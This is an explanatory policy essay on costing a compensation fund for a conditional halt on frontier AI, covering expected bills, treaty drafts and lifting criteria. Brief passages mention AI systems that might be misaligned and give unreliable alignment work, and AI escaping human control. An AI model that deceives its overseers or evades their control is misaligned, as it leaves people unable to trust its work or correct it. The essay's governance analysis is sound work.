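# Costing compensation when an AI pause has no fixed end date

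## Why the total bill cannot be known in advance

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the work of training their successors. A small number of companies do that work, most of them in the United States and China. Since 2023, campaigners, scientists and, more recently, some of the companies' own leaders have proposed slowing or stopping it, arguing that the models gain abilities faster than anyone learns to understand and control them.

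The proposals differ in how a stop would end. Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI systems, which would have a set end date. A conditional halt would stop frontier AI development and could not be relaxed or ended until developers and governments had met stated conditions, called lifting criteria, however long that took.

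During an AI pause, a state that hosts AI companies gives up tax revenue and investment, and a state that only buys AI gives up the use of better models. A compensation fund, financed by states or other bodies, would pay states for these losses, which might persuade some of them to join the pause or stay in it. If the pause has an end date, the fund's total bill is the annual payment multiplied by the length of the pause. For example, six months at $10 billion a year comes to $5 billion. If the pause has only criteria for lifting it, nobody knows in advance how long it will last, so the total cannot be calculated.

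### Where pause proposals stand in late 2026

Several of the best-known proposals would end a pause when certain conditions are met, rather than on a set date. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) asks for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outdo people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely, and strong public support for it. The statement had over 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and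 Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, quickly endorsed the proposal (Fauchet, 2026, *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*).

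None of these conditions has a timetable. Pachocki's milestone is a research result, and the Future of Life Institute's second condition is a state of public opinion. Laboratories cannot schedule either one. Fauchet, who wants a binding global agreement and distrusts voluntary ones, adds that AI changes so fast that any standard agreed today will need revisiting within a year or two. In that case, the criteria for lifting the pause can change while it is in force, and a funder that based its costing on one set of criteria in the first year may be paying until a different set is met in the fourth.

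Until 2026, most of the pressure for a pause came from outside the industry. That June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that the company said a real pause would need major developers in several countries, especially the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

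In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement calls on the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, but does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to some of the signatories and told Nolan that they want the ability to pause AI development rather than a pause itself.

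Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the signatories, but Amodei's later statements are hard to reconcile. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting model training, to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, Amodei appeared to soften this position. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives the fullest account, reporting that Amodei opposes a pause by Anthropic alone or by the US industry alone but would support a truly global and verifiable one. Amodei thinks such a pause is very unlikely to happen and even less likely to last, but says the parties should try anyway.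 Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports the same condition and says that the freeze would have to include China.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Amodei's first reason in November for calling a pause undesirable was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a verified global freeze would remove that objection. It would not remove another of his reasons, that the world forgoes benefits while it waits. A compensation fund would have to pay for those forgone benefits.

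Anthropic has carried out a very small conditional halt, reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, so it put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The relevant passage, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), describes the delay as "at least six weeks". The company gave no maximum, even though it was halting only its own work and applying its own standard.

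China's role in a pause and in paying for it is unsettled. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China, and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the Chinese commerce ministry's hostile reaction. A compensation fund for a global halt would need China as a funder, a recipient or both, so the dispute affects who would pay for the halt as well as who would take part in it.

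### No compensation fund appears to exist

No government or international body appears to have set up a fund to pay states for the costs of an AI pause. No formal proposal for one seems to have entered the public debate, though academic papers may contain a sketch. Amodei's September plan does not list compensation among its three steps, which are outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

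The most similar proposal is the Global Fund on AI, which the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI recommended in 2024. Inquirer's *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* (2024) reports that the fund would give developing countries access to models, computing power and training programmes. A later United Nations report took up the recommendation. The fund's purpose is nearly the opposite of compensating for a halt, since it would help states get more AI, and its organisers could decide each year how much help to buy with the money they have. A fund that owes recipients a set amount for every year of a halt could not limit its spending in this way, because the total depends on when the halt ends.

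### The expected bill

The sums from here on are illustrative. They assume a discount rate of 3% and a flat payment of $10 billion a year, which is a round figure chosen for easy division, not an estimate of what an AI pause would cost. The discount rate converts future payments into present value, which is what they are worth today. At 3%, a dollar due in ten years has a present value of about 74 cents, because 74 cents invested now at that rate would grow to a dollar by then.

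Write c for the yearly payment, r for the discount rate and λ (the Greek letter lambda) for the ending rate, the chance per year that a halt still in force ends. Suppose that λ stays the same throughout. The expected bill then follows in four steps:

1. The chance that the halt is still in force after t years is e^(−λt), which shrinks steadily towards zero.
2. If the halt is still in force then, the fund is paying at the rate c, and discounting reduces the worth of that payment to c × e^(−rt).
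3. Multiplying the chance by the discounted payment gives c × e^(−(r+λ)t).
4. Adding this up over all future moments gives c/(r+λ).

The ending rate works exactly like an addition to the discount rate. A payment ten years away counts for less today partly because later money is worth less, and partly because the pause may have ended by then, in which case the payment would not be due.

Take first a halt that will certainly last five years. There the formula is (c/r) × (1 − e^(−5r)), and the present value is about $46 billion. Now take an uncertain halt that lasts five years on average. An average of five years means an ending rate of one in five, so λ = 0.2, and the expected bill is 10/(0.03 + 0.2), or about $43 billion. (A rate of 0.2 gives an 18% chance of ending within any twelve months, slightly under a fifth, because it applies from moment to moment.)

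The fund pays out $50 billion on average whether the length of the halt is certain or uncertain. The uncertain halt appears $3 billion cheaper because part of its spending falls two or three decades from now, and discounting makes a dollar paid then worth little today.

The constant ending rate is the most doubtful assumption. It implies that a halt in its tenth year is no nearer to its end than it was in its first. If safety research builds steadily towards a known goal, this assumption is too pessimistic, and λ should rise with time. Amodei gives some support for this view, describing current models as an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong. But he argues in the same essay that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to show the dangers that matter. A halt also stops the supply of more capable models to study. If the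 lifting criteria concern systems well beyond those already built, researchers might learn what they can from existing models in the early years and then get stuck, and λ would fall.

A halt may end because researchers meet the lifting criteria, or because a large state walks out and the others follow. The formula adds the rates of these two endings together. If each has a rate of 0.1, the total is 0.2 and the expected bill is still $43 billion, but half of that rate comes from the prospect of collapse. If compensation works and nobody walks out, the ending rate drops to 0.1 and the expected bill rises to 10/0.13, or about $77 billion. A fund that holds the halt together therefore has a higher expected cost, and a low estimate may only mean that the estimator expects the halt to fail. Someone who shares Amodei's doubt that a global pause could last would put a high ending rate into the formula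 and get a low estimate.

### Planning for a long halt

The total bill depends on how long the halt lasts, and the average length is a poor guide to how long any single halt will last. With an ending rate of 0.2 per year, half of all halts would end within three and a half years, and one in twenty would last longer than 15.

| Chance that the halt is over by then | Length of the halt | Total bill, present value |
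|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 years | $33bn |
| 80% | 8 years | $71bn |
| 90% | 11.5 years | $97bn |
| 95% | 15 years | $121bn |
| 99% | 23 years | $166bn |

The 95% row uses the time at which the chance that the pause is still in force, e^(−0.2t), falls to 0.05, which is just under 15 years. Paying $10 billion a year for that long costs $150 billion in cash, or about $121 billion in present value. That present value is nearly three times the expected bill, even though the yearly payment, discount rate and ending rate are unchanged.

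A funder that set aside only the expected $43 billion, and invested it at 3%, would run out of money after about four years and eight months. There is a 39% chance that the halt would still be in force then, which is a poor risk for a state considering whether to give up frontier AI in reliance on the fund's promise.

Forecasts from people in the field have the same lopsided form. In EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), Amodei says that measures to slow AI worldwide might, in an optimistic scenario, give one or two extra years for safety work, with a smaller chance of more. This forecast is about a slowdown, so it doesn't give the rate at which a halt would end. But it puts most of the weight on short periods and sets no limit on the long ones, which account for most of a fund's spending.

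### Why the estimate can rise as money is spent

A treasury expects the remaining cost of most large public projects to fall as the work proceeds. A half-built bridge needs roughly the other half of its budget, overruns aside. The expected remaining cost of a conditional halt does not fall this way. With a known ending rate of 0.2, the expected remaining bill is $43 billion on the first day, and it is still $43 billion after five years and $50 billion of payments if the halt remains in force.

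The total bill is even harder to predict when the ending rate is itself unknown, as it would be for AI. Suppose half of experts think the lifting criteria are within reach and expect a short halt, with λ = 0.5 per year and an average length of two years. The other half think the criteria are very hard to meet and expect a long halt, with λ = 0.05 per year and an average length of 20 years. A funder with no way to choose between these views gives each a 50% chance.

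If the halt is of the short kind, the expected bill is 10/0.53, about $19 billion. If it is of the long kind, the expected bill is 10/0.08, or $125 billion. Half of each makes about $72 billion. (It would be a mistake to average the two ending rates first and put the result, 0.275, into the formula. That gives $33 billion, less than half the right answer, because it lets the hopeful view cancel years of payments that would really fall due if the other view were correct.)

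If the pause is still in force after five years, the funder can revise its opinion using Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability in light of evidence.

A short-type halt had a chance of e^(−0.5×5), or about 8%, of lasting five years, and a long-type halt had a chance of e^(−0.05×5), or about 78%. The funder began with even odds between the two types, so the initial chance was about 4% that the halt would be short-type and last five years, and about 39% that it would be long-type and last five years. The total chance of reaching the fifth anniversary was therefore about 43%. Because the long type accounts for 39 of those 43 points, the probability that the halt is long-type has risen from 50% to about 90%.

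The expected remaining bill for each kind of pause has not changed, because each kind has a constant ending rate, but the probabilities of the two kinds have. The overall expected remaining bill is now 90% of $125 billion plus 10% of $19 billion, or about $115 billion using unrounded probabilities. After paying $50 billion, the funder expects to owe more than it did when it signed.

| Years in force | Probability that the halt is long | Expected remaining bill |
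|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $72bn |
| 1 | 61% | $84bn |
| 2 | 71% | $94bn |
| 3 | 79% | $103bn |
| 5 | 90% | $115bn |
| 10 | 99% | $124bn |

The first estimate of $72 billion was an average over all possible outcomes. In 57% of them, the halt ends within five years and the whole bill averages about $16 billion. In the other 43%, it averages about $145 billion in the money of the first day, counting both what the fund has already paid and what is still to come. Each further year of the halt removes some of the cheap cases from the average, so the estimate rises although nobody has made an error and the costs have not overrun in the usual sense.

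Five years in, a finance minister would find it hard to explain to the public why $50 billion has been spent, the halt has not ended and the forecast has risen by 60%. Opponents will say that the government was wrong or dishonest at the start. The funder then has the most reason to leave, or to press for a lenient reading of the criteria for lifting the halt so that payments can stop. A recipient can foresee this before the halt begins, so it will give less weight to payments promised for the sixth year than to those for the first, and it may keep its AI laboratories ready to restart.

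The same updating can also lower the expected bill if the funder has evidence other than the passage of time. A research result that made the lifting criteria look reachable would raise the probability of the short case and immediately lower the expected bill. In the example, the funder learns only that the halt has not yet ended, which always raises the expected bill.

### Payments that grow with the forgone gains

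A flat payment suits a loss that stays the same each year, but potential recipients could reasonably argue that theirs would grow. Amodei expects AI to speed up economic growth greatly. If he is right, the gap between an economy with steadily improving models and one limited to today's models would widen each year. Investors have made a similar bet. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares. A state that gives up frontier AI might well refuse a fixed sum and ask for payments that rise with its losses.

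Let the payment start at c and grow at a rate g. The payment after t years is then c × e^(gt), and the same four steps lead to an expected bill of c/(r+λ−g). Growth subtracts from the bottom of the fraction what discounting and the chance of an ending had put there. With r = 0.03 and λ = 0.2, as before, the bill climbs slowly and then very fast:

| Yearly growth of payments | Expected bill, present value |
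|---|---|
| 0% | $43bn |
| 5% | $56bn |
| 10% | $77bn |
| 15% | $125bn |
| 20% | $333bn |
| 22% | $1,000bn |
| 23% or more | no finite value |

At 20%, growth in the payments exactly offsets the ending rate, so the expected bill is $333 billion, the same as for a flat $10 billion a year paid for ever. Once g reaches r+λ, each later year adds at least as much to the expected bill as the year before, so the total grows without limit. The bill for any halt that ends would still be finite, but the average over all possible halts is infinite because the long ones, though rare, are so expensive.

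Uncertainty about the ending rate means that slower growth in payments is enough to make the expected bill infinite. In the case of the divided experts, the long halt has λ = 0.05, so its expected cost is infinite once payments grow at 8% a year. A 50% chance of that halt makes the overall expected cost infinite too, however confident the optimistic half of the experts are that the halt will be short. Whether the expected bill is finite therefore depends on the slowest ending rate that the funder takes seriously.

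The funder is bound by the contract's wording, so if the text ties payments to forgone gains and sets no limit, the funder's own accountants cannot price the commitment. There are still good reasons not to take the infinite total literally. No economy's losses grow at 20% a year for ever; after 15 years at that rate, the yearly payment would have reached about $154 billion, 15 times the first. Part of the loss is also a delay, since a state that waits ten years for better models does eventually get them. And nobody can observe what untrained models would have earned, so the funder and recipient would have to negotiate a growth rate, with each favouring a different answer.

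### What a legislature can vote for

Three different figures can answer the question of what such a fund would cost, and they do different work.

The expected cost is the average over all possible lengths of the halt, $43 billion in the basic example. This is the right figure for comparing policies or judging whether a halt is worth its price, but a poor one for setting a budget. An insurer can plan on averages because it holds thousands of policies, and the cheaper ones offset the costly ones. A global AI halt would happen only once, so if it proved costly, there would be no cheaper halts to offset it.

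A percentile budget is the amount that would be enough in a stated share of cases. At 95%, it is $121 billion if the ending rate is known to be 0.2. If experts disagree about the rate, it is about $250 billion, because the 95th percentile for the pause's length is then about 46 years. A percentile budget stays finite even when the expected cost is infinite, so it is more useful when payments grow. With growth of 20% a year, the 95th-percentile bill is about $690 billion, a large sum, but one a government can compare with its revenue. The legislature has to choose the percentage, which determines the risk that it will need to approve more money later.

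Setting that money aside puts no limit on the debt. If the halt outlasts the budget, the funder still owes the next payment. Only a liability ceiling changes this, since it fixes the most that a funder can owe, however long the halt lasts. Suppose that the agreement limits payments to ten years. The funder can then never owe more than $100 billion in cash, or $86 billion in present value. Its expected cost hardly moves, from $43 billion to $39 billion, because halts of more than ten years are fairly unlikely and their late payments are heavily discounted. (A schedule of payments that decline by a fixed rule can also put a limit on the total.)

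Legislatures need the last two figures because they vote a definite sum for a definite period, and most cannot bind their successors to keep voting it. In the United States, the Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit the government to spending before Congress has appropriated the money, unless another law allows it. A promise to pay for as long as a halt lasts conflicts with that rule. A percentile budget gives legislators an amount to appropriate, and a ceiling lets them tell voters the worst case before payments begin.

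The ceiling moves the risk of a long halt to the recipient. With an ending rate of 0.2, there is a 14% chance that the halt outlasts ten years of payments, and with the divided experts the chance is 31%. If the payments grow by 20% a year while the ceiling stays at $100 billion, the money runs out after five and a half years, with a one in three chance that the halt is still in force. The recipient would then bear the whole cost of a halt it joined on the understanding that others would share that cost, and it would have known from the start roughly when the payments would end.

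## A draft AI treaty of unlimited duration

One of the most detailed draft texts for a conditional halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. The earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revises that text and adds long appendices. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presents the revised version as an example of what states could sign.

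Both versions stop the training of more capable general-purpose models but let people keep using existing ones. The revised text bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times that many. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. The text also restricts research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. A state seeking compensation would claim mainly for the improvements it forgoes, since it would keep the AI it already has.

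### How long it lasts and how a state leaves

In both versions, Article XV makes the duration unlimited. A state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must either transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to approved hands abroad or permanently disable them under supervision. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, requires 90 days' notice.

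Every three years, a review conference assesses how the treaty is working, but the halt continues even if the delegates agree on nothing. Opponents have to win agreement to end the halt, whereas under a sunset clause supporters would have to win a vote to keep it going. The two versions of the draft differ on whose agreement the opponents need.

| | Book-site draft | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
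| Governing council | 15 states, alongside a conference of all members | The United States and China at first |
| Amendments | Every member must accept, or the council recommends a change and no member rejects it within 90 days | Consensus of the council |
| Changes to technical limits | Majority of the council | The agreement's technical body, subject to a veto by any council member |
| Who pays the regular budget | All members | Council members only |

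Under the book-site draft, a single state could block an amendment to end the halt, including a state that wanted to keep receiving compensation. Under the revised version, the United States and China could end the halt together, and either could keep it in force alone.

Both versions also allow the halt to be relaxed without an amendment, because they treat the training limit as a technical matter. Officials could raise it from 10^24 operations to 10^25 and then to 10^26, ending the halt gradually over several years. A compensation contract would have to specify how much of the payment was still due after each step. The limit can also be lowered, which would increase the recipients' losses while the contract was running. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limit immediately, and the change can stand for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

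### Which lifting criteria could have a date

The articles of the revised agreement contain no lifting criteria. Scher and colleagues suggest some in their discussion of the text, and leave the details open to debate:

- a strong field of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with a years-long record of solving its problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
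- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions of their own, such as progress on unemployment or on the concentration of power.

The global project is the only item that governments could set dates for. They could agree to fund it in one year and open it in another, although they might still argue about whether it was being run cautiously enough. Controls on misuse are partly predictable, because legislatures can schedule laws and engineers can estimate how long hardware takes to build. For example, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips secure enough for inspectors to monitor remotely.

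Surveys can measure expert consensus, but nobody can set a date for reaching it. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. Repeating the survey would show whether that share was falling, but somebody would still have to decide how low it must fall to count as consensus.

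The requirement for a years-long record sets an earliest date for ending the halt but no latest one. Suppose that "years-long" means five years and that the count starts when the halt does. The halt then cannot end before its fifth anniversary unless it collapses. If the ending rate of 0.2 from the earlier illustrative case applies only after the fifth year, the expected bill rises from about $43 billion to about $84 billion.

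Lifting the ban proposed in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would depend on "broad scientific consensus" about safety and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues offer their agreement as an example of how such a prohibition could work in practice. Public support is fairly easy to measure, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the institute published a poll of 2,000 US adults in the same week as the statement. However, the statement does not specify which country's public has to agree, or by what majority. An American poll cannot establish public support in China, and one serious accident could reverse opinion in either country.

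The prohibition proposed in the statement is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, which makes them minimum requirements. A government could accept that both had been met and still keep the ban. Funders who wanted their payments to stop once the conditions were met would need a separate clause in the compensation contract.

### The argument for preparing for decades

Scher and colleagues think that the halt might have to last for decades. They argue that alignment is probably a difficult technical problem and that it is hard to be confident that a proposed solution works. Experts also disagree widely about how difficult it is. A pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but it might not be enough. They therefore prefer an agreement that can last for decades but that leaders could end early to one that might expire too soon. They expect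 governments to need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse of AI and concentrated power, even if alignment turned out to be easy.

The halt could be much shorter if AI systems did the alignment research themselves. The paper gives two reasons not to count on this. The earliest systems able to help might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and building stronger ones would bring back the danger the halt is meant to prevent. The systems might also be misaligned, which would make it hard for researchers to get reliable work out of them.

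These are good reasons to prepare for a halt of decades, but they do not show that it will last that long. Critics say the paper blurs the difference between needing decades and possibly needing them. That difference greatly affects a funder's expected bill. On the same illustrative figures, compensation has a present value of $198 billion if the halt is certain to last 30 years, but an expected present value of $122 billion if it is equally likely to last five years or 30.

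Some of the same critics, who would prefer to keep developing AI slowly under international control, object that the plan has no clear exit. Its defenders reply that the governing body can revise the limits once developers produce credible safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and that officials will by then know far more than anyone drafting criteria now. The critics answer that a body approving new development case by case would be running the programme they already prefer. They also argue that banning so much AI research would slow alignment work, because researchers learn from experiments on capable models.

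The defenders' reply shows that the halt can end, but it doesn't help a funder estimate when, because the power to revise the limits has no timetable. If the critics are right about research, the plan's own restrictions would also make the halt less likely to end in any given year, which would raise the expected cost of compensation.

### What the budget covers

The revised agreement's only funding clause requires members of the governing council to pay assessed contributions (compulsory shares of the budget) on a scale that the council sets. This money supports the technical body, whose staff track chips, check what people use them for, monitor restricted research and test new models. The clause does not specify an amount or a budget period. In the book-site draft, all members contribute on a scale derived from the United Nations' scale, with a floor and a ceiling. As in the UN, these presumably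 limit each member's share of the budget, not its liability. Members may also contribute voluntarily to safety research and to the peaceful use of safe AI.

Neither version appears to pay states for what they give up. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they do not estimate those costs. The payments they discuss go to private owners and individuals.

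The paper's appendix on finding chips includes "storage and compensation programs" for chip owners. A government could buy the chips, or let owners keep them in a monitored facility and offer cheap electricity in return. It could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. The paper rates these programmes as very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, but gives them no role in finding the largest domestic data centres, which are hard to hide. It also says the US government could seize chips under the Constitution if it paid their owners appropriate compensation.

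Researchers might receive money too. The paper's precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. The paper puts the number of researchers at top AI companies at around 5,000. Paying each an assumed $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 billion a year. A government buys a chip once but might have to support researchers for as long as the halt lasts, so the total cost of this smaller programme would be open-ended, like that of compensating states.

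The treaty offers states access to AI chips, rather than money, as an inducement. Members may own, make and trade chips under supervision, while the agreement presumes against any sale to non-members. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) drew a parallel with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, describing access to nuclear power as a sort of compensation for states that gave up the bomb. Access to chips requires no yearly payment, so its cash cost does not rise if the halt lasts longer. But it is weak compensation, because many of these states could already buy chips before the treaty. It also gives them nothing for the better models they would have had later.

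Scher also warned that AI is a far larger industry than those restricted by earlier treaties. The market for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, was worth about $10 billion when states agreed to ban them, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion in 2025. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it compares the size of a market with the share value of a company. Scher roughly estimated that the AI industry is one and a half orders of magnitude larger, or about 30 times.

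### What a funder would owe

Suppose that negotiators added a clause paying recipients $10 billion a year, in total, for as long as the agreement was in force. The funders' commitment would depend on which period their accountants used:

| Period counted | Cash | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period, 12 months | $10bn | $9.9bn |
| Until the first review, 3 years | $30bn | $29bn |
| The pause that may be too short, 5 years | $50bn | $46bn |
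| A halt of 30 years | $300bn | $198bn |
| No end | No limit | $333bn |

A funder could argue for the top row because it can leave the treaty on a year's notice, while a recipient could cite the unlimited term to argue for the bottom row. The three-year figure would suit a legislature best, but the review conference cannot stop the payments, so the funders would owe the fourth year's money even if their legislatures had not appropriated it.

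If compensation came from the revised version's regular budget, the United States and China would pay all of it at first. If they split it equally, a 30-year halt would cost each of them $99 billion in present value. They also host most frontier AI companies, so the two largest potential claimants would be the only funders. The book-site draft spreads the cost across all members, so every recipient would pay part of its own compensation.

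Other states would also have strong claims to compensation. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. The council could limit the world's yearly output of AI chips, and neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands would have a seat on it at first. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the agreement without signing it, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A fund open only to signatories would then exclude Taiwan, which is among the places with the most to lose.

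The exit terms would require the United States or China to give up a huge stock of chips, so either funder could more easily stay in the agreement and stop paying than withdraw openly. The revised version has no specific penalty for missed contributions, and because its council acts by consensus, a defaulting member could probably block any ruling against itself. An unpaid recipient would have little leverage, because carrying out a threat to withdraw would mean giving up its own large chip clusters and facing sanctions or worse if it restarted frontier development. The book-site draft gives recipients more protection, because a majority of its 15-member council could find the funder in violation and call for sanctions.

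## AI pauses with a set term, and how long a pause can hold

Other proposals set an end date for an AI pause, but the funder still can't be certain how many yearly payments it will owe. A five-year pause would require five payments if it ended on schedule. Under two proposals published in July 2026, however, a pause could continue past its planned end for an unknown time or collapse before reaching it.

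### Five years to agree on lifting criteria

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents among arms-control and environmental treaties, including the START agreements on nuclear missiles, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Some had a fixed term: START was to run for 15 years and its successor, New START, for ten, each with a possible five-year extension. Others have no end date. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

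Negotiators therefore have no tested wording for lifting criteria, and funders can't use these treaties to estimate how long such criteria take to satisfy, because the treaties had none. They do give some evidence of how agreements break down. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after 30 years, and Russia suspended its participation in New START three years before the treaty expired.

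Finke then rated possible conditions for relaxing or ending limits on AI. The limit in question is a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train a model, so AI would still improve somewhat through better data and algorithms. The ratings use four tests:

- accuracy, or how well the condition tracks the real level of risk, even if companies or states try to manipulate it
- verifiability, or how easily everyone can tell that the condition holds
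- sovereignty, or how much control the signatories keep over their own decisions
- precedent, or how well the condition has worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
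| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Criteria to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's qualitative judgements, but they show why the choice is hard. Finke considers accuracy the most important test, and a fixed time limit does badly on it, since AI will not necessarily be safe after five years. Expert consensus does better. The signatories could appoint a council of AI safety experts and raise the cap only with its approval. But a government might worry more than the council about unemployment and less about AI escaping human control, or might be more willing to take risks. It would then have to accept the council's judgement on when its own industry could restart.

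A count of AI-related incidents is easier to check, but a state that wanted to keep the restrictions in place could cause incidents on purpose. Compensation could give it a motive, because a state that was paid more than it lost would gain from every extra year of restrictions.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would draw up criteria for lifting the pause, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories could not agree on the criteria by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, compared with 12 months in the MIRI draft. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond before an outside state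 finished building one and caught up with them.

Finke admits that under a fixed term, developers who are confident that the agreement will lapse can spend the five years preparing to go faster afterwards, for example by stockpiling chips. The signatories might then have to tighten the limits in response, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. A known expiry date would also give companies and other interested groups an obvious moment to lobby governments over renewal. Compensation could make the problem worse, since recipients could spend it on preparing to restart unless their contracts forbade this.

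At the illustrative rate of $10 billion a year, a two-year extension would raise the present value of the payments from $46 billion to $63 billion. But the five-year limit applies only if the signatories fail to agree on criteria for lifting the pause. If they do agree, a second phase begins and lasts until those criteria are met. With an ending rate of 0.2 from then on, the expected bill is about $84 billion, the same as for the MIRI draft with a five-year minimum.

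A funder could therefore save money by rejecting every set of criteria that the new organisation proposed. Finke's main version requires all the signatories to agree, so a single funder could block the criteria. Finke suggests a possible variation that requires agreement only from a chosen group of signatories, which would weaken the funder's veto unless the funder belonged to the group. A separate rule ending compensation after the fifth year would remove the financial reason for obstruction, but recipients would then bear the whole cost of the second phase.

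### Plan A's pause from 2035 to 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation for governments, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's (2026) summary in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

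Unlike a full halt, the plan lets AI keep improving until 2035, under a limit that both countries raise together. During the pause, people can use existing expert-level systems, and an enormous number of these systems work on alignment. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo recorded in July 2026, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would still have paid jobs by the mid-2030s.

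Most of the compensation in the scenario is for job losses caused by AI. Governments limit the growth of computing power, sell tradable permits for it and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. These sums depend on the AI that the plan allows producing extraordinary economic growth. A total halt on new models would not produce that growth to pay for compensation.

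The plan offers states benefits in kind. Countries other than the United States and China would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI wealth. Alexander calls this a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because those countries could do little with AI on their own. China would gain access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept, and that the plan avoids the question of how to divide the gains after a slowdown.

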